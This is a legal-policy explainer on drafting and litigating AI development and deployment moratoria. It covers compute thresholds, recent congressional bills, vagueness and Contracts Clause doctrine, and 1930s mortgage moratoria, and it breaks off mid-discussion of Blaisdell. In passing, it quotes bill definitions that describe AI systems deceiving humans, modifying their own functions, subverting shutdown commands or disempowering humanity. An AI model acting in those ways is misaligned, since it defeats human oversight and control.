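# Moratoria on AI Development and Deployment: How to Draft Them and Defend Them in Court

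## What a moratorium is and how it can be challenged

A moratorium is a legal order that an activity stop for a limited time or until a stated event occurs. The law-dictionary definition in FindLaw's *Moratorium* covers an authorized delay in paying a debt and, more broadly, any waiting period that an authority sets. American governments have ordered moratoria on mortgage foreclosures, evictions, offshore drilling, homebuilding and, in 2026, data center construction.

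The best-known call for an AI moratorium came in March 2023. An open letter, whose signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. If that could not happen quickly, the signers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter contained nothing else about the law. A commentator for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) pointed out that the debate that followed also contained hardly any legal analysis.

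Anyone who drafts a moratorium has to decide which activity stops, whom officials may exempt, and what ends the order. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) describes an order with all three parts. In 1981 the agency, which California and Nevada had set up to control building around Lake Tahoe, halted construction that stripped vegetation or covered the ground on the land most likely to wash soil into the lake. Some builders on the Nevada side could still get permits if the agency made certain findings. The order would end when the agency adopted a permanent regional plan. Two years later the agency still had no plan, so it passed a stricter resolution, suspending all project reviews and refusing new proposals. That lasted another eight months, until the agency adopted the plan in April 1984.

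An AI moratorium might pause development, which means training a model, or deployment, which means making it available for use. Defining when the pause ends takes as much care as defining what it covers. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) counted 14 states that had considered data center moratoria by June 2026, and their bills end in different ways. Georgia's would run to a fixed date, December 2028. South Carolina's would last until the legislature adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework", which might never happen. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause together with an environmental report due no sooner than 18 months after enactment, so the pause would end at least six months before the report was due.

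### Three forms, and two kinds of discretion

A blanket moratorium covers everyone in a defined class and gives no official the power to excuse anyone. A statute might, for instance, forbid anyone to deploy before 2029 a new model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. (That total is the model's training compute, and bills often use it to pick out frontier models, the most capable of their time.)

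The same statute becomes a general moratorium with a relief clause if it lets a court or agency adjust or lift the ban in an individual case. Drafters often tie relief to a good-cause standard, under which the court or agency decides based on the reasons shown in that case.

A suspension order stops one named developer or model while others continue. Bills taking the general and the individual approach were both before Congress in autumn 2026. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) compares the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would impose a general pause on advanced AI development, with the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government intervene against a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

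People call both relief clauses and suspension orders "discretionary" because both leave something to an official's discretion, but they lead to different lawsuits. Under a relief clause, the legislature has already imposed the stop and the official can only grant exceptions, so the plaintiff is a developer whom the official turned down, kept waiting, or treated worse than a rival. A suspension order is imposed by the official, and its target will argue that no statute authorized it, that the evidence was thin, or that there was no hearing.

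If courts treat AI models as speech, a relief clause raises a further problem because it resembles a licensing scheme for speech. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that such a scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. They are more worried about an outright moratorium on protected speech, which they think would come close to a classic prior restraint, a rule that forbids speech before it occurs and that courts presume to be unconstitutional. On this view, a tightly drafted relief clause makes a moratorium easier to defend.

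A regulator with the power to impose a moratorium on a particular company may be accused of singling it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot easement from one homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. The Supreme Court held that even a "class of one" can claim unequal treatment if the government had no rational basis for the difference. Mark and Scher consider it highly unlikely that a developer would win on this theory, but they advise regulators to document the noncompliance that led them to act against one company and not another. A general ban carries less of this risk, as the Supreme Court observed about the Tahoe building moratoria.

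### The other "AI moratorium"

In 2025 the phrase "AI moratorium" usually meant a proposal in Congress to freeze state laws on AI, which would have restricted regulators rather than developers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, would have kept states and municipalities from enforcing virtually any rule aimed at AI for ten years. That would have included a state moratorium on frontier models.

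Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) recounts that large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, made the freeze a top priority and that two White House technology advisers backed it. In the Senate, its supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", added exceptions, and tied it to federal broadband money. A late compromise would have cut the term to five years. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, that deal collapsed during the final votes, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated it, joined the senators trying to remove the provision. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

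LawAI, a legal research institute, called the freeze unprecedented because it would have displaced a very broad category of state law without replacing it. Congress had deregulated by preemption before. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state rules on fares and routes but left alone state laws on airport zoning, pilot licensing and lost luggage.

Lawmakers later revived the idea in narrower versions. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported a bipartisan House draft that June. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By November, one of its two sponsors was proposing to let more protective state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*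 (2026).

### Three ways to last

A moratorium can fail in court, in politics, or because the emergency behind it ends. A drafter who guards against one of these failures may make another more likely.

Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop data center projects of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, so no court reviewed it. The Rockefeller Institute reports that Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed this one if it had exempted a project already under way at a former mill in the town of Jay. But an exemption for one named project invites other builders to sue over unequal treatment. A clause allowing any applicant to seek relief might have met the governor's objection with less legal risk.

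A legislature can also replace a law before a court decides a challenge to it. In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The court then granted a joint motion to stay enforcement, according to HR Dive. In May the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

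The end of an emergency is the least obvious of the three dangers, because it can undo a law that was valid when it passed. Congress controlled rents in Washington, D.C., after the First World War, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the controls as an emergency measure. In May 1922 Congress declared that the emergency still existed and extended the controls for two more years. A landlord challenged the extension, and in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) the Court held that a law that depends on an emergency may stop operating if the emergency ends. Courts owe respect to a legislature's finding about present facts, but they need not ignore an obvious mistake. A finding about the future, the Court wrote, "can be no more than prophecy". The Court applied the same principle to Minnesota's mortgage moratorium in 1934.

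A legislature that justifies an AI moratorium by an emergency cannot fully control how long the moratorium lasts, whatever end date the text contains. The Tahoe agency instead justified its moratorium by the need to pause construction while it wrote a plan. That justification holds as long as officials are really working on the plan and finish within a reasonable time.

### The grounds of attack

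Challengers have six main lines of argument, and some of them work only against certain governments.

Challengers can argue that the body that issued the order lacked the authority to do so. An agency or county has only the powers that a legislature gave it, and under the major questions doctrine the Supreme Court expects clear words from Congress before a federal agency decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that restrictions on model release would need a new act of Congress. Challengers can also dispute the agency's reasons for the order. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court sets aside federal agency action that the agency has not reasonably explained. This test does not apply to Congress, which is one advantage of putting a moratorium in a statute.

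Property and contract claims concern who bears the cost of a moratorium. An owner may argue that the moratorium is a regulatory taking, a burden on property so heavy that the Constitution requires compensation. A company whose deals are disrupted may invoke the Contracts Clause, which forbids states to impair contracts. If a takings claim succeeds, the government usually has to pay the owner, but the moratorium stays in force.

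The speech argument is that building or releasing a model is expression. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI made this argument against Colorado, calling the development of a model an "expressive act". Due process claims concern whether the developer had notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before losing something of value. Under preemption, federal law can displace state law, and state law can displace local law, so a federal moratorium can't be challenged on this ground.

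Developers rarely rely on just one legal ground. xAI's complaint against Colorado included claims under free speech, due process, equal protection and the commerce clause, which limits how far a state may burden trade across its borders.

### Levels of scrutiny

When a challenger invokes a right such as free speech or equal protection, the court must decide how strong the government's justification has to be. It chooses among three tests, and that choice often settles the case.

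Rational basis review is the most lenient standard. The measure need only bear a rational relation to a legitimate interest, and the court will accept any conceivable justification, even one the legislature never considered. Courts use it for ordinary economic rules, such as the state restrictions on selling eyeglasses that the Supreme Court upheld in 1955. Under intermediate scrutiny, the measure must relate substantially to an important interest. Mark and Scher give the example of a ban on televised public service announcements after 10 p.m., which limits when people may speak, regardless of subject. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a measure narrowly tailored to it. It would apply to a law that banned images of cannabis in those announcements, because that law restricts speech by topic.

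A one-year ban on deploying models above a compute threshold could fall under any of the three levels of scrutiny. If a court sees deployment as commercial conduct, rational basis applies and the government very probably wins. If the court sees it as speech but accepts that the threshold depends on the amount of computation and not on content, intermediate scrutiny applies. If the judges think the real target is what the models tell people, strict scrutiny applies. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that engineers write, and probably the text that people produce with a model, but not the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. When they wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not ruled on software as speech or on the output of language models. They advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection and draft accordingly.

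### Facial and as-applied challenges

A facial challenge attacks a law as a whole, and an as-applied challenge attacks its use against one party. Suppose a state forbids anyone to deploy a new frontier model for a year. A trade association brings a facial challenge if it asks a court to strike down the entire law. A hospital brings an as-applied challenge if it argues only that the state cannot constitutionally block the hospital's diagnostic model.

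Facial challenges are harder to win. The challenger ordinarily has to show that the law would not be valid under any circumstances, or that it lacks any "plainly legitimate sweep", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In speech cases, the challenger need only show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. Even this standard can be hard to meet. In *Moody* the Supreme Court set aside two rulings on Florida and Texas social media laws because the lower courts had looked mainly at Facebook's News Feed and similar services, while the laws seemed to cover direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services too. In 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to reject facial challenges to a California law, a decision that the Harvard Law Review examined in *NetChoice, LLC v.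 Bonta* (2026).

This helps the defender of a broad moratorium. A ban on all frontier models would also cover systems that steer machinery or design molecules, where the speech claim is weak. A trade association would have to address those uses before it could get the whole law struck down.

The Tahoe landowners' case shows the risk of a facial challenge. They argued that merely enacting the building moratoria entitled every affected owner to compensation, and on appeal they did not contest the trial court's finding that they would lose under the usual case-by-case test. The U.S. Supreme Court said they faced "an uphill battle" and ruled against them. It also explained that owners who bring a narrower claim must often first apply for whatever variances or waivers the law allows. Until they do, nobody knows how far the restriction goes, and a court will generally not find a taking. If courts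 applied that rule to AI, a developer could bring its takings claim at once under a blanket moratorium but would first have to apply for relief if the moratorium had a relief clause.

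## Deciding what stops, at what threshold and until when

Three bills in the 119th Congress, which ends in January 2027, made very different choices about what stops, at what threshold and until when.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March as S. 4214, would freeze construction of the data centers where developers train and run their models. According to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, its sponsors wanted to buy time for federal rules on AI. Six months later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House). The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that it would pause work on every model above a computing threshold. It would also permanently outlaw superintelligence,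 roughly AI that outperforms people at most mental work.

The oldest of the three bills is S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a federal testing program and bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). None of the three has become law, and supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

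| | S. 4214 | S. 5493 / H.R. 10538 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Training, modifying and fine-tuning covered models; deploying unreleased ones | Deploying a covered model without joining the testing program |
| Threshold | AI work "at scale", or more than 20 megawatts plus high-power racks or liquid cooling | At least 10^25 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations |
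| Who can move the threshold | Congress | The new department's secretary, every year | The Secretary of Energy, if Congress approves |
| What ends the stop | New laws on listed subjects that expressly end it | A fully staffed department with safety rules in place | The developer's own compliance |
| Sanction | None stated | Up to 20 years in prison; a 10-year ban from the industry; loss of a company's charter | At least $1 million a day |

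### The activity

A construction freeze is easy to police because the building site of a large data center is hard to hide, but it affects AI only indirectly. S. 4214 leaves existing data centers running, and a developer can train a bigger model on the same machines by running them for longer. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, completes 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so its owner could train a model with that much computation every month throughout the moratorium.

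The bill has two alternative tests for an AI data center. A site qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. It also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts (the threshold in Maine's vetoed bill, LD 307) and has either liquid cooling or racks built for at least 20 kilowatts each. Those numbers are easy to check, but the second test doesn't require the site to do any AI work, so it would cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather forecasting.

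The bill is better drafted against evasion. It treats connected sites under common control as one, so a company couldn't get under the threshold by splitting a campus into 19-megawatt parcels and giving each to a different subsidiary.

Under S. 4214, construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" covers half-finished buildings too, and the bill has no exemptions. The bill also doesn't define "upgrading", so an operator who replaces failed chips with a newer type because the old one is no longer sold might be breaking the law. A drafter could prevent this by permitting repairs that don't raise a site's total computing capacity.

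S. 4214 also states no penalty for violations. The Secretary of Energy may issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The government could probably also ask a court for an injunction, but a company that needs no more permits would face few other consequences.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop training directly. During the pause, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train) a covered model, or deploy one that was not already public. Barrett reports that Casar said "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," and models already on the market would stay there.

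A ban on modifying models can also prevent safety fixes. If a company discovered that its released model gave useful help with a pathogen, it would normally fine-tune the model to refuse, but the reported terms would forbid that. The company could still withdraw the model or filter its answers. A drafter who wants to freeze capabilities but still permit safety fixes should allow changes that only remove a dangerous ability, and should name the official who checks them.

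A ban on deployment doesn't restrict work inside the laboratory. S. 2938 defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, so the company's own use doesn't count. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* recounts Casar's emphasis on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves. That is one of his main targets, but a deployment ban would miss it because a laboratory can do it for years without releasing anything.

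S. 2938 is also by far the mildest of the three. A developer can avoid the ban by joining the Energy Department's program and giving the department the information it requests, which may include code, training data and model weights. The model doesn't have to pass a test, so the developer may deploy it even if the department reports risks.

### Counting training compute

Two of the bills define advanced AI by training compute, and the tenfold gap between their thresholds decides which companies each would cover. For a standard language model, a good approximation is

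C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

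A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers this model, but S. 2938 does not. The model would reach the Act's threshold at about 5.6 trillion training tokens and the S. 2938 threshold at about 56 trillion.

A regulator can misapply the formula by using the wrong N. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, then N is 50 billion, and training on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations. That is below both thresholds. A regulator who entered the full trillion would get 9 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the pause applied.

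Whether the bill applies can also depend on which operations count. After the main training run, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and further training strengthens whatever worked. Suppose the 300-billion-parameter model generates 40 trillion tokens of attempts and is then trained on all of them. The extra training takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, just under the S. 2938 threshold. Generating the attempts takes another 2.4 × 10^25, at two operations per parameter per token. If those count too, the total is 1.23 × 10^26 and the bill applies.

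S. 2938 is ambiguous about which computing power counts. It refers to the computing power used to train the system, but its definition of computing power includes the resources used to run models. A drafter should state whether the total includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, for generating training text with a model, and for training any older model from which the new one learned.

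Even with a perfect counting rule, a threshold of 10^26 operations misses some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. So a bill that two senators wrote in 2025 for "advanced" systems would have missed most of Anthropic's releases the following year. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. A regulator who relied on outside estimates would misclassify some models, so the statute should require developers to report their own counts.

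A lower threshold attracts the opposite complaint. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, criticized another draft bill that treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks has a point about any fixed threshold, because more companies can afford to reach it as chips get cheaper, and it can end up covering ordinary startups. But training methods also improve, so a dangerous model that needs 10^26 operations today may need far fewer in a few years and could then fall below the threshold.

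The bills differ on who can change the threshold. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution, which needs the president's signature like any other bill. The threshold would therefore probably stay where it is. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year.

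Annual adjustment keeps up better, but an official who can raise the threshold can exempt a whole group of developers. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a secretary who would raise the threshold to 10^28. If the drafter wants a blanket moratorium, the statute should let the secretary lower the threshold but not raise it.

### Cost, capability and perplexity

Drafters favor compute thresholds mainly because a developer can calculate compute before training starts. A developer can also calculate cost in advance, and the AI Kill Switch Act covers models that cost at least $100 million to train (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). But cost depends on accounting. A company that owns its chips can spread their price over many projects, while a rival that rents the same chips pays the full rate for one.

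Neither number measures danger. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would instead base duties on what a system can do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which also has a compute threshold, would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

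These descriptions need to be much more precise before a court could apply them. As written, they would cover a chatbot that deceives humans by bluffing well at poker and, arguably, a coding assistant that modifies its own functions by editing its settings file. Help with weapons design should be measured against what people could already learn from a library. A workable statute would have the regulator publish the tests, the passing scores, and the tools and time that testers may give the model, because all of these affect the result.

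Capability tests also come too late for a development pause. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so by the time a model fails the test, the developer has already done the forbidden training. The drafter could require tests at intervals during training, but a developer might then have to abandon a run after spending most of the money.

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would use a different measure of progress, perplexity, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Researchers can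 forecast the score fairly well from the planned compute and data, so a regulator could apply a perplexity limit before training.

Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. Perplexity also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 500. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 64. A statute would therefore have to measure prediction per character or per byte. It would also have to use secret text for the test, because a model predicts a passage much better if it saw that passage in training.

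Compute is still the best available trigger for a pause on training, provided that someone can lower the threshold. A pause on deployment gives the drafter more options. The statute can use a low compute threshold to decide who must submit a model for testing, and the test results to decide which models have to wait. S. 2938 includes the compute-based testing requirement but attaches no consequence to the results.

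### Can a criminal law ban "superintelligence"?

Because the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes prison terms, it must satisfy a due process rule that compute thresholds rarely violate. A criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and it must not invite arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification, because it left each officer to decide what identification was good enough.

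The sponsors changed their description of the ban within three weeks. An early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That arguably described models already on sale. The September 3 announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, added systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. By September 23 the wording had narrowed to an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", according to the release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

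The narrower wording still leaves out much of what an engineer would need to know. It doesn't specify whether the system must beat an average adult or the best expert in each field. It also doesn't list the domains, so nobody can tell whether a system has mastered most of them. To apply the part about destroying humanity, a jury would have to assess something that has never happened.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is probably the most useful precedent for a defendant. A federal law lengthened the sentences of people who had earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary example of the earlier crime and estimate how risky it was. The Supreme Court held the provision void for vagueness. But it said that a standard based on risk is usually acceptable when a jury applies it to what the defendant actually did. Prosecutors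 would rely on that statement, since the jury would have a real model to consider. The defense would answer that the jury would still have to imagine what the model might do to humanity.

The government's best argument is that the offence has a mental element. The Standard reports that prison could follow if a person recklessly breached certain provisions, and recklessness ordinarily means ignoring a substantial risk one is aware of. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the Court said that a requirement of this kind can make a vague law fairer, particularly by ensuring that defendants had warning. It also noted that a business can often ask the regulator what a rule means. Neither point is a full defence of the ban, because a person can't be aware of a risk that a system is superintelligent without some idea of what the word covers, and there is no regulator to ask until the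 new department opens.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* raises a similar worry about bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with broadly human-level ability. Some proposals define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, and the essay objects that a law has to act before the harm occurs. It recommends precise thresholds and strict liability, under which the government need not prove a guilty mind. That combination suits a fine for exceeding a compute limit. But if the law carried a 20-year sentence and used the current definition of superintelligence, strict liability would remove the government's best answer to a vagueness challenge.

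A drafter can fix most of this vagueness by having the regulator make the difficult judgment before anyone faces prosecution. The statute could require the department to publish tests for superintelligence and to notify a developer in writing when its system meets them. Only a developer that carried on after the notice would commit a crime. S. 2938 also has a long definition of superintelligence, but that definition only guides the department's research, so nobody can be imprisoned because it is vague.

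The pause and the permanent ban should also be in separate sections, with a severability clause that asks courts to keep the rest of the act if they strike down one part. Putting the pause in a separate bill might win over critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Before the bill text came out, he opposed a permanent, unilateral ban but accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years (Marcus, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026).

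### When the stop ends

A fixed date is the clearest way to end a moratorium. Georgia's proposed data center moratorium, for example, names the month in which it would expire. But the date may arrive before the government is ready, as it would have under New York's one-year pause. Companies can also plan around the date. If the moratorium stops only deployment, they can keep training models and release them all as soon as it ends. Extending the moratorium requires a new law, and if the original rested on an emergency, that emergency must still exist under the *Chastleton* rent case.

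Ending a moratorium on an event can match the length of the pause to the work it is meant to make possible. S. 4214 does this badly. Its moratorium lasts until Congress enacts laws that "ensure" federal review of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses from AI, and a share of the industry's wealth for the public. Under those laws, future data centers must not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change, and they must create union jobs without any government subsidy. Affected communities must be able to reject them. One of the laws must also expressly end the moratorium.

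Requiring Congress to end the moratorium expressly is good drafting, because otherwise developers could sue after every new AI law and argue that Congress had met the conditions. But the requirement also makes the conditions almost irrelevant in court. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later one could repeal the moratorium even if electricity bills had doubled. Without such a law, the moratorium would continue indefinitely.

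S. 4214 also orders the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. That order is in a separate section with no end clause. A law that ended only what the bill calls "the moratorium under this subsection" would leave the export ban in force.

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has issued the required rules, so its end depends on the executive branch. Large departments always have vacancies, so a literal reading of "fully staffed" could keep the pause going indefinitely. A president could also prolong it by not nominating a secretary, and the Senate could do so by not confirming one. A president who wanted to end the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue minimal rules. A safer draft would name specific events, such as final rules taking effect.

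Even then a lawsuit can upset the schedule. When the Tahoe agency adopted its regional plan in 1984, California sued the same day because it thought the plan protected the lake too little. A federal court blocked the plan, and building on sensitive land remained barred until the agency adopted a new one in 1987. An AI statute that ends a pause when rules take effect should therefore specify what happens if a court later strikes down the rules. Otherwise the government will claim that the pause has revived, and developers will respond that it ended for good.

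Some proposed conditions for ending a moratorium don't specify who decides whether they have been met. S. 4214 quotes a call by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until the world has developed and implemented proper safeguards, which might take decades. These are reasonable aims for a campaign or a treaty, but a domestic statute also needs an official to make that decision.

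Instead of setting an end date, a statute could end the pause when an official makes a specified finding, such as the Secretary of Energy finding that developers can reliably shut down any model above the threshold. A finding can track the evidence better than a date can, but the secretary may never make it. A court can order an agency to make a decision that a statute requires, though it generally can't dictate the outcome. If the secretary does lift the pause, opponents can sue and argue that the reasons were arbitrary. The statute should set a deadline for each decision, list the evidence that the secretary must consider, and specify what happens if the secretary misses a deadline.

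S. 2938 shows how mismatched dates can cause problems even in a bill that isn't meant to stop anyone for long. Its ban on deployment would apply from enactment, but the Energy Department would have 90 days to create the program that developers must join. Read literally, the bill would bar every covered deployment for up to three months. The program would also expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, while the ban has no expiry date. A court would probably excuse developers from joining a program that no longer existed, but a sentence in the bill could have settled the point.

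The choice of ending also determines who benefits from deadlock. Supporters of a moratorium with a fixed end date need a new law to extend it, while opponents of an open-ended one need a new law to stop it. Either law is hard to pass. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* gave the Sanders-Casar bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for Democrats from January 2027. Both are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump, who opposes this kind of regulation.

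A drafter can rely less on any one ending by combining two. A training pause might end 60 days after final safety rules take effect or two years after enactment, whichever comes first. The two-year limit protects developers if the department never finishes the rules, and gives the department a reason to hurry. If Congress wants to allow an extension, it can let the secretary extend the pause once, for six months, based on written findings about current risks. Those findings would also give a court something better to review than a prediction Congress made two years earlier.

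## Blanket stay or relief for good cause: the mortgage moratoria of the 1930s

During the Great Depression, more than half the American states passed laws to delay mortgage foreclosures. *Iowa's Mortgage Moratorium Statute* (Benton 1984) counts 28, while *The American Response to Farm Crises* (Lawless 1988) lists 25. Some legislatures delayed every foreclosure for a fixed period, and others let judges grant or refuse delays case by case. Courts reviewed both kinds of law within a few years, and these cases are the closest American law comes to a direct comparison of the two.

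A legislature can delay a foreclosure at several stages. The lender sues or advertises a sale, and the sheriff auctions the property. In many states the borrower then has a redemption period, often a year, in which to pay and get the property back. If the auction brings in less than the debt, the lender can ask for a deficiency judgment, which makes the borrower pay the difference. In 1933 hardly anyone bid at these auctions, so a lender could often buy a farm for very little and still pursue the farmer for almost the whole debt.

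### Minnesota: a short stay for everyone, a longer one on application

Minnesota tried a blanket stay first. In February 1933, under pressure from thousands of protesting farmers, Governor Floyd Olson ordered sheriffs to stop foreclosing on homes, farm machinery, livestock and crops until May 1. *Depression Jurisprudence Revisited* (Amundson and Rotman, 1984) quotes his admission that he had held back earlier because he doubted his legal authority. By early March the legislature had passed a law that let sheriffs postpone sales, and the Minnesota Supreme Court later held Olson's order unconstitutional.

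The Minnesota Mortgage Moratorium Law followed in April. Two of its provisions took effect without an application for relief. If a redemption period was about to run out, the act extended it until 30 days after the law's approval. The act also barred lenders from suing for a deficiency until the redemption period ended.

A borrower who wanted a longer delay had to apply to the district court, with notice to the lender. The judge could extend the redemption period for as long as seemed "just and equitable", but not beyond May 1, 1935. In return, the borrower had to pay all or a reasonable part of the property's income or rental value, which went toward taxes, insurance, interest and the debt. The judge could revise these terms if circumstances changed.

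The act left judges to decide which borrowers deserved a delay. A farmer who owed more than the farm was worth had little to save. According to Amundson and Rotman, one test judges developed was whether the borrower had considerable equity, meaning the property was worth much more than the debt.

The act was tested in a case about a boarding house in Minneapolis. John and Rosella Blaisdell lived in three of its 14 rooms and rented out the rest. They defaulted on their mortgage, and on May 2, 1932, their lender bought the house at auction for $3,700.98, the full amount of the debt. The Blaisdells had a year to redeem it, and Minnesota passed the moratorium act two weeks before that year ended.

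The automatic extension gave the Blaisdells 16 more days. A judge then gave them until May 1, 1935, on condition that they pay $40 a month, the fair rental value of the house. That came to $960 over two years, but taxes, insurance and interest would use up most of it. Lawyers for both sides calculated that the Blaisdells would still need $4,258.82 to redeem the house by then, which was less than its value of about $6,000.

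### Why the Supreme Court upheld the Minnesota act

The lender argued that the act violated the Contracts Clause. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that states always keep some power to protect vital public interests, even when this affects contracts. An emergency doesn't create new power, he reasoned, but it can be a good reason to use the power states already have. He then gave five reasons why Minnesota had used it properly.

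Hughes first considered whether the emergency was real. The legislature had declared one, and he found that facts any judge could see supported the declaration. Minnesota's attorney general had told the Court that corn was selling for as little as eight cents a bushel and that iron production had fallen below 15 percent of normal. Hughes also found that the act protected a basic interest of society rather than favoring particular people.

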